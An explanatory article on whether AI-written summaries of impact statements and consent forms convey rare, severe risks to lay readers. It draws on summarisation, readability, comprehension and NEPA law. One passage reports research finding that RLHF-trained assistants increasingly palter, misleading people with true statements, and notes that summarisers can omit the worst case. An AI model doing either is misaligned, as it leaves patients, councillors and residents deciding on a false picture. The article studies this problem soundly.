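# How accurately AI-written plain-language summaries convey tradeoffs to lay decision makers

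## What is a consequence summary, and when is it accurate?

A consequence summary is a short text that tells someone facing a choice about its likely good and bad consequences. A leaflet about an operation can be one, as can the two-page digest of a mining proposal that a town council reads before it votes. Most people who rely on these summaries are lay decision makers, who must choose or vote without training in the field, such as patients, residents, councillors, and volunteers considering a clinical trial.

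The full account of the consequences is in a longer, harder document. For a large public project in the United States, this is the environmental impact statement (EIS), which a federal agency must write before taking an action that would significantly affect the environment. An EIS can run to hundreds of pages of hydrology, traffic modelling and economics, and the rules on how it must treat unlikely disasters have changed over the decades. In medicine, it is the informed consent form, which lays out the risks, benefits and alternatives for a patient or trial participant before they agree. Consent forms are shorter than an EIS but can still be long. *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the forms seven South Korean hospitals use for liver surgery averaged nearly 1,500 words.

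Specialists have long written plain-language summaries, which are short versions of technical documents for readers without training in the field. Many publishers now require one with a research manuscript (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025, *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*). A consequence summary has a narrower purpose, because its reader has to act on it.

These summaries are increasingly written by large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text in response to an instruction. Given a document and a request for a summary, the model writes the summary a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the document, the request and the words so far. This process does not produce a list of what the model left out. Oh and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o to rewrite each liver-surgery form for a first-year middle school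 student "while ensuring that all essential information is retained". The instruction did not define "essential", and deciding what is essential is most of the difficulty.

### A town and its project

In an invented example, a project is certain to bring a town $10 million but may also do damage. The full technical report gives the odds of damage.

| Damage | Chance | Chance × damage |
|---|---|---|
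| None | 90% | $0 |
| $20 million | 9% | $1.8 million |
| $1,500 million | 1% | $15 million |
| Expected damage | | $16.8 million |

Expected damage is the average damage across many towns facing the same odds. Here it is $16.8 million, which is $6.8 million more than the gain, so a town that weighs only averages should refuse. Nearly nine-tenths of the expected damage comes from an outcome with a 1% chance.

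Suppose the councillors read only this: "The project will bring the town ten million dollars. There is a nine percent chance of twenty million dollars in damage." A councillor who multiplies the damage by its probability gets an expected loss of $1.8 million, weighs it against the $10 million gain, and votes yes. The vote costs the town $6.8 million on average. That loss is the town's regret, the value lost by acting on the summary instead of the full document. A tester could use it to score the summary.

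Both sentences are true. A fact-checker with the technical report open would find nothing to correct.

### True sentences and missing ones

The fact-checker tested what researchers who study summaries call faithfulness, the degree to which the source supports everything in the summary. The evaluation method *FineSurE* (2024) requires that a summary not distort information in the source or add anything that a reader could not infer directly from it. The town's summary meets both requirements.

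The summary omits the downside tail, the unlikely but severe outcomes of a choice, which the source included and the reader needed. *FineSurE* scores omissions separately, under completeness, which it defines as the inclusion of all the source's key facts.

A summary can mislead even if every statement in it is true. *JANUS* (2026), which tests how AI models present facts when they have a goal to serve, draws on psychological research into paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. The test in *Truth and Deception* (2026), a work of economic theory, is whether the recipient of a message would have acted differently if fully informed. The town's summary fails that test whether or not anybody meant to deceive. Paltering normally implies a motive, but an AI model could drop the worst case merely because the report gives it one line in an appendix, and the harm to the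 town would be the same.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some evidence that selective truth harms people's decisions. It measured how well people chose in a marketplace task after talking to an AI assistant, and estimated the harm from four habits of speech: empty rhetoric, vague hedging, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. It compared the assistant before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people rate highly. After the training, the estimated harm from paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the paper's scale of lost value, and became the largest of the four. People in the task did choose worse, but the size of the effect may not carry over to summarisers, which have less reason to palter than a sales assistant does.

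Omissions are also harder to catch than errors. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, point out that an omitted fact leaves no stretch of text to inspect. They instead change one fact in the source ("three quarters" of schools becomes "two thirds"), keep the summary fixed, and measure how much less probable an AI model finds the summary afterwards. The probability should drop if the summary contains the fact and change little if it omits it. On 80 matched pairs of summaries, the method ranked the one with the omission as more suspect about 76 to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%, and the best rival method that looked only at the text scored 64%. Subtracting the effect of harmless rewording reduced the method's accuracy to around 60%, removing most of its advantage. The method also requires the user to name the fact to look for.

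Counting omissions requires first deciding what belonged in the summary. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for checking AI summaries of hospital records, separates salience (does this sentence of the record belong in the summary?) from coverage (is its content there?). It learns salience from summaries that clinicians wrote in the past, estimating the probability that a clinician would have included each sentence. This is sensible for a discharge note, which clinicians write for other clinicians. It is less suitable as a standard for lay decision makers, because if past writers habitually left out rare disasters, the rare disasters will not count as missing.

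Something similar could happen in general-purpose tests. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, had eight models summarise 150 documents from news, government reports, medical papers and conversations. For the English versions, annotators judged 86 to 89% of what GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote to be faithful, but the summaries contained only 50 to 55% of the key facts. Summaries are supposed to leave things out, so which facts are missing matters more than how many, and the list of key facts gives little help in judging that. The researchers built it from categories that recur in human-written summaries, and the categories for government reports (governance, evaluations, recommendations, regulation and financial information) and medical papers (findings, diseases, experiments, treatment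 and prevention) don't include one for risks.

Those three models have since been replaced. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with human-written ones on news, science, legal and other material. On a five-point scale, crowd raters scored the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower on coherence than those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. This is a concern because lay readers can judge how well a summary reads but have no way to judge how informative or faithful it is.

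### What a readability score measures

The commonest yardstick for plain-language writing tests neither faithfulness nor completeness. A readability score is a number, computed from word and sentence length, that estimates the schooling a reader needs. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A Flesch-Kincaid score of 8 is supposed to mean that an American eighth-grader could follow the text. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues developed the formula for the US Navy in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (1975). They gave 531 enlisted personnel a standard reading test, then had them fill in the blanks in 18 passages from Navy training manuals with every fifth word missing. They assigned each passage the reading grade at which half the readers could restore at least 35% of the missing words, and fitted the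 formula to those grades. They thought readability formulas were accurate only to within about one grade, and warned that a writer can lower the score on any formula that includes sentence length simply by cutting sentences in two.

Only those two ratios affect a text's grade. "The dam will hold" and "The dam will fail" both have four words and four syllables, so both score −2.2. Leaving out a fact can even improve the score. The two-sentence summary of the town's project has 21 words and 29 syllables, which puts it at grade 4.8. Adding the sentence that would have changed the vote, "There is also a one percent chance of a catastrophic failure costing one and a half billion dollars," raises the grade to 6.4. An editor told to bring the text down to a fifth-grade level would cut that sentence.

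Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, showed that a text can score well even when it makes little sense. They took the output of a sentence-simplification program and inserted a full stop at a random point in every sentence. The average Flesch-Kincaid grade, where lower means easier to read, fell from 5.0 to 1.4. When they also replaced the longest word in each sentence with "the", it fell to 0.2.

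The Flesch-Kincaid score is meant to measure ease of reading, but it doesn't do that particularly well either. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) found that it was the most popular measure in research on plain-language summaries. Its correlation with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers was 0.16, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Most formulas scored one summary as college-level though readers found it fairly easy, probably because it contained the phrase "acute respiratory distress syndrome". The summary explained the phrase, but the formulas don't account for explanations. AI models' ratings matched people's more closely, with correlations up to 0.56. *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* (Cardon and Doğruöz, 2025) tested more than a thousand linguistic features besides the classic formulas, and on single sentences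 none of them correlated with people's ratings of simplicity above 0.22.

### What a reader needs in order to choose

A list of key facts can miss the point, and a summary can score higher on readability by missing it, so the standard has to come from the reader's decision. Decision-relevant completeness is the degree to which a summary contains what a reader needs to make the same choice they would make after understanding the whole source. The summariser doesn't need to know which choice is right, only to avoid changing the one the reader would make.

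The nearest published measurement comes from finance. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) took 300 management discussions from the quarterly reports of large American companies and had GPT-5.4-mini compress each to about 4% of its length. Two other AI models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then read either the original or the compressed version and rated the company's prospects as bad, neutral or good. The rating differed between the two versions in 31.5% of cases. The same model rereading the same original changed its rating 7% of the time, so noise explains some of these differences but not most of them.

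The researchers also sorted the facts in each report into headlines, boilerplate and context, meaning caveats, comparisons and offsetting signals. Context made up 25% of the facts in the originals and 9% in the summaries. When they restored the missing context to summaries that had flipped a verdict, the original verdict returned in 37% of cases, compared with 16 to 19% when they restored the same number of boilerplate or random facts. Most of the flips survived, so missing context is at best part of the cause. The deciders were also AI models, and a person might overlook a caveat that a model picks up, or the reverse. The study does show that compression can change a decision well beyond what noise would explain, and that summaries disproportionately drop caveats, the class of fact to which a downside tail usually belongs.

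A consequence summary that reports only expected values can hide a risk of ruin. In the town's case, expected values would have been enough, because expected damage of $16.8 million against a gain of $10 million favours refusing. But suppose the chance of the worst case is halved to 0.5%, and the other 0.5% moves to no damage. Expected damage is now $1.8 million plus $7.5 million, or $9.3 million, and the average favours the project by $700,000. Suppose also that the town's whole budget is $200 million. The worst case is seven and a half times that, so the town would not survive it, and there would be no later projects over which gains and losses could average out. A summary that gave only the two averages would be true, and would include the number that the first summary got wrong, but the councillors could still vote for a one-in-200 chance of ruin without knowing it.

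They might also vote for it knowingly. A town with good insurance, or a national government with hundreds of such projects, could reasonably accept the risk. The contents a summary needs therefore depend on its reader, and a writer who does not know the reader's circumstances has to give the size and chance of the worst outcome alongside any average. A summary cannot list every conceivable catastrophe, or it would be as long as the EIS. A workable rule is to include an outcome if it would change the choice of some reader the text is meant for, as the town's worst case clearly would.

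### Truth, completeness and choice

It is easy to confuse whether a summary is true, whether it is complete, and whether the reader chooses well with it. The town's first summary is true but incomplete, and the town chooses badly. A councillor who distrusts the developer might read the same two sentences and vote no, choosing well despite the incomplete information. Another might read a complete summary, treat 1% as zero, and choose badly by voting yes. *Truth and Deception* also allows for an untrue statement that does no harm because the listener knows the speaker's bias and corrects for it.

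*Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that omitting critical information from answers led to little or no increase in harmful plans. It studied AI assistants that store a user's preference for short answers and then leave out information critical to a decision. To test whether the omissions did harm, the researchers had another model, GPT-6 Luna, play a non-expert who saw only the situation, the question and the reply, and then made a plan. Harmful plans made up 20% of the total in the baseline condition and at most 23% in any other. The researchers' explanation is that GPT-6 Luna filled the gaps from its own knowledge and became less confident when an answer was very short. The experiment included no human readers, and a patient with a one-page leaflet about liver surgery may not know that information is missing.

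## How well do people understand impact statements and consent forms?

Scoring a summary by regret assumes that someone with the full document would understand it. Suppose the councillors in the invented town had received the whole technical report, but only a quarter of them had understood the line about a 1% chance of $1.5 billion in damage. The rest would have voted much as readers of the two-sentence summary did. Compared with the full report, an AI summary that dropped the line would leave that quarter worse informed, while one that stated it plainly would help the rest. Judging AI summaries fairly therefore requires knowing how much people learn from the documents they would otherwise read.

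### A flood project in Joliet

The clearest evidence on impact statements comes from Sullivan, Kuo and Prabhu (1997), in *Communicating with Citizens*. They gave 373 students at the two public high schools in Joliet, Illinois, a one-page, single-spaced description of a real project to control flooding on Hickory Creek. The Illinois Department of Transportation had prepared it as part of an environmental impact statement. The researchers chose students on the theory that if teenagers could follow the text, most adults could too.

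Of the students, 113 read the original text. Another 128 read the same text with three pairs of pictures, each showing the creek as it was and as it would look with new concrete or earth banks. The remaining 132 got the pictures and an edited text. Everyone also received three maps from the environmental impact statement. The students read for about 20 minutes, handed the material back and took three tests. One had five multiple-choice questions on facts about the project, such as how much of the creek would get a vertical concrete wall. In another, students picked the three images out of nine that showed the finished creek. The third had twelve true-or-false statements about the environmental effects.

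The table gives the average scores. Those for the original text come from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign press release *Environmental Impact Statements Need To Be Made Easier To Decipher*. The figures in brackets are a rough estimate of how much the students knew, after removing the points that blind guessing would earn. On a true-or-false test, a score of 83% becomes (83 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50), or 66%.

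| Test | Guessing | Original text | With pictures | With pictures and editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts of the project | 20% | 42% (28%) | 58% (48%) | 81% (76%) |
| Picking out the finished creek | 33% | 40% (10%) | 80% (70%) | 89% (84%) |
| Environmental effects | 50% | 57.5% (15%) | 79% (58%) | 83% (66%) |

With the original text, 70% of students did no better than chance on two of the three tests, and even the best readers did poorly. The students had some advantages over a resident who opens the full environmental impact statement, since they had only one page to read and knew a quiz was coming. But unlike the students, a resident can look things up again.

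The improvement was large, and it held for students who read at or below the national average. Sullivan and colleagues set 70% as the mark of adequate understanding, by analogy with a C grade, and scores for the edited version with pictures exceeded it on all three tests. That mark is less demanding than it sounds for the environmental effects, because a student can score 70% on true-or-false questions by knowing 40% of the answers and guessing the rest.

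The editing was simple, and the editor charged $75 for it. A reading expert helped the researchers draw up seven rules: open with an overview, add headings, phrase them as questions, make them stand out, use local landmarks, explain technical terms where they occur, and put strings of measurements into bullet points. For example, the editor explained "channelized" as "(straightened and deepened)" and replaced a surveyor's station number with Washington Street. These readers understood more from the edited text, although it was almost half a page longer, about one and a half times the length of the original. By contrast, much of the advice on plain language is about cutting, and an AI model asked for a short version has to cut.

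Sullivan and colleagues never tested the edited text without the pictures, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the editing. Among students who had the pictures, editing added 23 points on the facts, 9 on the picture test and 4 on the environmental effects, the only test that dealt with harm. The pictures had already brought scores on the last two tests close to 80%, which left less room to improve.

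The description the students read for that test did not cover the project's environmental effects, so they had to infer them. The paper prints three of the twelve test statements, which say that construction would mean digging up the creek bed, that the creek would lose its natural appearance, and that the work would spare the homes of animals living in the water (which is false). A student who has seen a picture of a concrete channel can answer at least the one about appearance without reading anything. All three statements also concern effects that are close to certain. The pictures showed the banks as the engineers intended them to look, which cannot show how likely a wall is to fail in an extreme flood. The experiment is strong evidence that lay readers can learn what a project involves, but it offers no evidence on whether they can learn about its unlikely, severe harms.

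### Plain language in impact statements

The Hickory Creek text was easy for its kind, with a readability score at the level of the second year of high school. Sullivan and colleagues contrast it with 23 federal land management plans whose reading levels Gallagher and Patrick-Riley measured in a 1989 study. The easiest of those plans required three years of college. Sullivan and colleagues doubted whether such light editing would be enough for documents that hard.

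Mattern (2009), in *Reader-Friendly Environmental Documents*, quotes the federal regulations of the time, which required US agencies to write an environmental impact statement (EIS) in plain language that the public could readily understand. In 1985 a federal court in Oregon held that an EIS must translate technical data for all its intended readers, and in 2004 an appeals court ruled that documents are unacceptable if the public cannot decipher them.

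Mattern, a consultant who worked on such documents, blames their poor quality partly on fear of lawsuits. Agencies add material when critics complain that something was not considered, although opponents take only a fraction of a percent of these documents to court. Technical reviewers ask for more detail in their own fields, and hardly anyone reads the draft as a resident would. Mattern argues that agencies also leave out what a project is good for because they are defensive. A resident reading a conventional EIS may therefore struggle to find the harms, because they are buried, and the benefits, because the writers were embarrassed to state them.

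Washington State tried a different style, with question headings, more graphics and a narrative order. The first EIS to use it, for the Alaskan Way Viaduct, won professional awards and the Environmental Protection Agency's highest rating. Those honours came from people in the field and do not measure what residents understood. Some reviewers suspected the statement was oversimplified, which Mattern calls a misunderstanding.

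One of Mattern's own examples suggests that the reviewers had a point. A traditional EIS classes an intersection as congested if drivers wait more than 80 seconds on average or if traffic exceeds 100% of the intersection's capacity. The reader-friendly version describes a congested intersection as one where a driver might wait between one and two minutes. This is much easier to read, but it omits the capacity test, so an intersection running over capacity with shorter waits is congested only under the original definition. The omission may matter little in a traffic study, but skilled human writers also change the content when they simplify, and AI summaries should not have to meet a standard that those writers do not.

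*Improving Regulatory Efficiency with Readability* (McKie, 2022) reports one of the few experiments on the summaries themselves, with regulators as readers. The regulators received one of four kinds of text, easy or hard to read and complete or incomplete. They spent 77% less time on the easy versions but were no more satisfied with them. The experiment was meant to compare both accuracy and speed, but the paper gives no result for accuracy, so we can't tell whether the regulators understood as much in less time or simply skimmed. These readers were also professionals, and even they spent an average of 40% of their reading time on the summary.

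The European Union's directive requires developers to give the public a short version of an environmental impact assessment. According to an Irish guide, legalguide.ie's *Envir Impact Assessment*, the minimum a developer must supply includes the project's main environmental effects, the alternatives the developer studied, and a non-technical summary of this information. Most countries' systems have a similar rule, according to Eijssen and de Jesus (2015) in *Non-Technical Summary*, a tip sheet from the International Association for Impact Assessment. They recommend 10 to 20 pages, and they advise that the summary should contain nothing that the main report does not and should never gloss over or minimise significant effects. Researchers now ask for much the same in AI summaries, where the first of these requirements is called faithfulness.

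Summaries of impact statements have often fallen short. Eijssen and de Jesus describe summaries pasted together from the main report, with few graphics and no clear message, and public complaints that some were publicity brochures for the developer. They base this on reviewing the documents, not on testing readers. IEMA's *Effective Non-Technical Summaries for Environmental Impact Assessment* (2023), a British advice note, defines a summary's purpose as letting the public understand a development and its "likely significant effects". Read literally, that definition would allow a summary to omit a disaster with a 1% chance of happening.

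In *Investigating communication of findings in Environmental Impact Assessment*, Bond, Retief and colleagues (2024) think the problem goes beyond writing style. They write that laws around the world assume publishing a written report communicates its findings to decision makers, and they call this assumption naive after decades of evidence against it. They would like researchers to explore several remedies, including AI.

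### What people take from consent forms

Consent forms are shorter than impact statements, and a doctor or researcher usually goes through them with the reader, but they are still hard to read. Zai, Faro and Allison (2024), in *Unveiling readability challenges*, applied the Flesch-Kincaid formula to 5,239 forms from American clinical trials and found an average grade of 10.99, against a recommended 8. In Tanzania, *Readability of health research informed consent forms* (2025) found a median of 10.1, with 89% of forms above grade 8. British guidance recommends an even lower level, a reading age of 11 (Dodd, Rowland and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding the small print*). The formula is a crude guide to understanding, but these grades are close to that of the Hickory Creek text, whose readers learned very little from it.

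People who join trials seem to learn more than the Joliet students did. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, a 2015 meta-analysis, pooled the results of earlier studies for each part of the consent form. About 76% of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time, 74% understood the potential benefits, and 67% understood the risks and side effects. The margins of error are wide enough (65 to 81% for benefits, 57 to 75% for risks) that the gap between benefits and risks could be chance.

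The pooled studies also tested whether participants could name at least one risk. Only 55% could, one of the lowest figures in the analysis. Even this probably overstates how many understood the most serious risks, because naming any risk counts. A participant in a drug trial who mentions nausea passes, whether or not they know that the drug might cause liver failure. The studies therefore provide very little evidence of how many participants knew the worst that could happen or how likely it was.

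Other studies give weaker evidence of the same pattern. In *A survey of study participants' understanding of informed consent* (2016), 199 people in an acupuncture trial rated their own understanding. Their ratings averaged 4.6 for understanding that participation was voluntary, 4.2 for possible benefits and 3.8 for risks and discomforts. People are poor judges of what they have failed to understand, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

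*Patients acceptance and comprehension to written and verbal consent (PAC–VC)* (2023) compared a written consent form with a spoken explanation. Patients given the written form scored 100 out of 100 on the benefits of taking part and 33 on side effects, while those given the spoken explanation scored 70 and 71. The written form seems to have conveyed the benefits much better than the harms, but this result may not hold up. Nearly all the average scores are multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests that each group had only a dozen or so patients.

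Another difficulty is that nearly all of this research tests memory. *The reality of informed consent*, a systematic review from 2021, found that every questionnaire but one asked participants to recall what the form contained. In the exception, they could search the text for the answers. Participants answered up to five years after consenting, and four studies did not report the interval. The share who understood that taking part was voluntary varied accordingly, from 54% to 96% across studies.

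Low recall exaggerates how many people consented without understanding. A patient might read that an operation carries a 1% chance of death, think hard about it, agree, and be unable to give the figure a year later. Recall can also overstate understanding, since a patient may repeat "one percent" correctly without knowing whether that is high for this kind of operation. These errors would matter less if researchers asked participants what they would do if the risk were, say, ten times larger. A patient whose answer never changes either has firm reasons or has not taken in the number, and a follow-up question could separate the two.

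### Shorter and simpler forms

Older studies suggested that shortening or simplifying consent forms helps people understand them. *Protecting Vulnerable Research Subjects in Critical Care Trials*, a 2011 review, describes one study in which people retained more from a short form written at a grade 8.7 reading level than from a standard form at grade 12. In another, readers understood a sixth-grade form significantly better than one at grade 16, the level of a university graduate.

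In the largest test, a concise consent form did not significantly improve understanding. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (2017) took place within START, an international trial of when people with HIV should begin antiretroviral drugs. Researchers randomly assigned 154 clinics to use either a concise or a standard form, then surveyed 4,229 participants. About 80% of those with the concise form understood why the trial assigned people to treatments at random, compared with 82% of those with the standard form. After adjustment for differences between clinics, the gap was under one percentage point. Total comprehension scores did not differ significantly either.

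Shortening the consent form neither reduced nor improved understanding. This weakens the argument that participants need every page, but it also gives no evidence that AI summaries would help just by being shorter. Length may matter less than conversations with clinic staff, which both groups could have. The main outcome measured only whether participants understood one fact about how the trial worked, so it would not show whether the shorter form left them less informed about a rare side effect.

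Other trials have the same limitation by design. Benatar, Mortimer and colleagues (2012), in *A Booklet on Participants’ Rights to Improve Consent for Clinical Research*, randomised 282 hospital patients to a standard form or to a shorter or simpler one with a plain booklet, which aimed to improve understanding of participants' rights. The revised Common Rule, which governs much research on people in the United States, now requires consent forms to begin with key information, in effect a summary of consequences. *Experimenting with modifications to consent forms in comparative effectiveness research* (2022) used an imaginary trial to test versions of that opening summary and of the passage on compensation for injury. Rewording the compensation passage made no observable difference to how likely people were to enrol.

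*Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution* (Feinberg, Gajra and colleagues, 2024) is the trial that comes closest to testing readers on harm. The researchers rewrote four sections of a consent form for a bowel cancer trial, lowering the Flesch-Kincaid grade from 12.3 to 8.2. In the US state of Georgia, 192 adults answered true-or-false questions on both versions. The average score was 9.15 out of 15 with the original and 10.53 with the simplified version, while guessing would give 7.5. About half of the readers scored higher with the simplified version, a third scored the same, and 15% scored lower.

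Four of the fifteen questions were about side effects. The average score on those rose from 2.71 to 2.81, a difference small enough to be chance. The scores for the four sections of the original form add up to the reported total of 9.15, but those for the simplified form add up to 9.69, not the reported 10.53. If the section scores are right, simplifying the form raised the average total by 0.54 questions, well under half of the reported improvement.

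Feinberg and colleagues print one section, on the purpose of the study, in both versions. They cut it from 416 words to 203 and lowered its reading level to grade 7.5. The simplified section omits the original's statement that patients will have a tumour biopsy before treatment, two scans and blood tests, but adds a useful warning that nobody has yet used the two drugs together to treat this disease. A full consent form would presumably describe the biopsy under its procedures, but a patient who stopped reading after the simplified section would not learn about it. A comprehension test that used only questions both versions answer would not detect the difference.

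## What must a summary say about unlikely but severe outcomes?

A faithful summary can mention a possible disaster only if the full document does. Americans have argued since the 1970s about whether an environmental impact statement (EIS) must mention unlikely disasters. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which dates from 1970, requires federal agencies to report the environmental effects of their major actions, but Congress did not say what to do about effects that will probably never happen.

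Courts were the first to address this question. *A Functional Approach to Risks and Uncertainties Under NEPA* (Aagaard, 2012) describes an early case about licensing two nuclear reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission conceded that a meltdown could be severe but called the environmental risk extremely low because a meltdown was so improbable. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. accepted this, reasoning that some events are too improbable to deserve much consideration. The same court heard a very similar argument in 2026. In the years between, the government required agencies to describe the worst case and later withdrew every government-wide rule on the subject.

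### The worst case rule

In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a small body within the White House, issued regulations that bound the whole federal government. One of them dealt with gaps in knowledge, and CEQ reprinted it in the Federal Register (1986), the government's official journal, when it replaced it. An agency that lacked information about a significant harm had to take these steps:

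1. Make clear that the information was missing.
2. Obtain it, if it was essential to choosing between alternatives and the cost was not exorbitant.
3. Otherwise, weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the harm.
4. If it went ahead, include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was.

The rule was narrower than its name suggests, because it applied only when information was missing. The invented town's technical report gives the odds, so it would not have triggered the rule. When the rule did apply, it required giving readers both the size of the worst outcome and some idea of its likelihood.

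*Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989), a critical article by a former Environmental Protection Agency lawyer, recounts an example that the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) gave in 1981. If an agency planning a cooling water facility did not know how many young fish the intake would trap, it would have to disclose that the whole commercial or sport fishery might be lost.

Courts enforced the rule strictly. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), the Army Corps of Engineers had dismissed as remote the chance that a supertanker would spill its entire cargo at a planned oil port in Galveston, Texas. The judges agreed that the chance was remote but ordered an analysis anyway, because such a spill could happen and would devastate the bay. They did not require analysis of imagined disasters that had no firm basis in evidence.

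The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, went further in two cases about spraying herbicides on Oregon forests. In 1983 it ruled that an agency could not omit a worst case just because it was unlikely. In 1984 it indicated that even a 1-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe would need analysis. The Bureau of Land Management had found no credible data that the herbicides caused cancer at any dose, but the court also required the agencies to assume that they did, because nobody had established a safe dose.

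CEQ had already tried to limit the rule in August 1983, when it proposed guidance letting agencies ignore harms of extremely low probability. Nicholas Yost, who had led the drafting of the regulations as CEQ's general counsel, objected in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* (1983). He argued that an agency that does not know what a dangerous project will do, and cannot or will not pay to find out, should at least look at the worst that might happen. A probability threshold would defeat the purpose, since such an agency has little basis for calling the worst case improbable. CEQ withdrew the guidance within six months.

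It then rewrote the regulation itself, dropping the requirement for a worst case analysis in April 1986. An agency that could not get the information now had to say so, explain why the information mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the harm using methods that scientists generally accept. Agencies still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, provided that the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, was not pure conjecture, and fell within the "rule of reason", the courts' standard for how far an agency has to go.

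The new wording changed less than its critics feared. The Galveston spill would probably still have qualified, since everyone agreed that a tanker could lose its oil, but the assumption that the herbicides cause cancer would not have. Readers were no longer guaranteed a description of the worst case when there was little scientific evidence about it.

The Ninth Circuit continued to require worst case analysis after the rule mandating it was repealed. The Forest Service wanted to designate forest land in Washington State for a major ski resort, but was unsure how the resort would affect a migrating herd of mule deer. The court ordered an analysis of the worst case, presumably the loss of the herd, because it thought the repealed rule had only written down what NEPA already required. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court disagreed and upheld CEQ's 1986 version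 of the rule. The explicit duty to evaluate unlikely catastrophes therefore rested on a regulation, which a later administration could repeal.

### After the regulations

The wording on catastrophes stayed in the regulations through rewrites in 2020 and 2024. Congress amended the statute itself in 2023, and *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Scarlett, 2025), guidance from CEQ's chairman, describes the changes. An EIS must now cover "reasonably foreseeable" effects, a phrase that Congress did not define. Agencies need to do new research only if it is essential to the choice and the cost and time are reasonable. They also face deadlines and a limit of 150 pages per EIS, or 300 for a project of extraordinary complexity, not counting citations and appendices.

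In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order under which the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) had issued binding rules. CEQ withdrew all its National Environmental Policy Act regulations, including the rule on catastrophes, with effect from 11 April 2025, and made the withdrawal final on 8 January 2026. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains that CEQ lacks the authority to bind other agencies without the order, a reason unrelated to catastrophes.

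Each agency now writes its own procedures. Most of the new procedures closely follow a non-binding model, the Council on Environmental Quality's *Agency NEPA Procedures Template*, according to Harvard EELP's tracker *Agencies Narrowed NEPA Requirements*, last updated in August 2026. The template does not mention low-probability catastrophes. If an agency cannot get information at a reasonable cost, it must disclose that the information is lacking. It no longer has to explain why the gap matters, summarise the existing evidence, or evaluate the possible harm.

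The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) shows that at least one department made this choice deliberately. Some members of the public had asked Interior to keep a duty to apply accepted scientific methods to gaps in the data, but Interior declined because it designed its new handbook to promote efficiency and certainty. Its staff are to record the gap and carry on. Interior kept one safeguard, which bars staff from using the shortcut that exempts routine actions from detailed review if an action has highly uncertain and potentially significant effects, or unique or unknown risks. An unknown danger can therefore still lead to a longer document, but the gap rule does not require the writers to analyse that danger.

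Whether officials must include an unlikely catastrophe now depends largely on the phrase "reasonably foreseeable". The template defines it as "sufficiently likely to occur" that a person of ordinary prudence would take the effect into account. People of ordinary prudence insure their houses against fires they do not expect, because a fire would ruin them. By that reasoning, the definition covers the town's 1% chance of catastrophe. But an official could also focus on "sufficiently likely" and leave it out. The 1986 regulation ruled out that second reading by stating that a low probability does not exclude a catastrophe, whereas the template leaves the matter to the agency's judgement. This is a practical question for the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many of the large federal dams in the western states. Its *BOR 2026 NEPA Guidance Document* (2026) tells staff to use the definition in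 Interior's handbook.

The page limits add to this pressure. The template requires a responsible official to certify that the agency judged anything the EIS treats briefly or leaves out to be comparatively unimportant to the decision. Appendices may hold data and calculations but no extra substantive analysis. A summariser who receives only the main text would miss any information about a rare accident that appears only in the appendix calculations.

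The repeal also removed the requirement in the 1978 regulations that every EIS include a summary, normally of no more than 15 pages, covering the major conclusions, the areas of controversy and the issues still to be resolved. The required topics did not include severe outcomes, although a disputed risk would count as a controversy. The template does not require a summary. An agency can still write one, but residents can be less sure of finding a short version for which the agency itself is responsible.

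### "Small" nuclear accidents

Even an agency that has studied a possible disaster at length can describe it in a way that hides how severe it would be. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers renewing an American reactor's licence, it relies on a generic environmental impact statement for issues common to all plants. The statement, revised in 2024, rates each of these issues as small, moderate or large. It rates the environmental impact of severe accidents, which substantially damage a reactor's core and may release radioactive material, as "small".

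The Commission rated the "probability-weighted consequences" of a meltdown, which are the harm multiplied by the chance of the accident, as low. It did not mean that a meltdown would do little harm. Beyond Nuclear, a campaign group, and the Sierra Club challenged the rating in *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026). They argued, for two reasons, that the Commission had underestimated the chance of an accident, but they did not dispute multiplying the harm by the chance.

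One reason the groups gave was that old components fail more often, so the Commission should have used a failure rate that rises over time instead of a constant one. They cited 2014 documents in which the Commission's own staff identified gaps in knowledge about ageing. They also cited a 2012 ruling in which the same court refused to let the Commission rely on its inspection programme in place of studying future leaks from spent fuel pools. The Commission replied that its maintenance rules keep failure rates roughly constant and that it had followed up the 2014 gaps with years of research.

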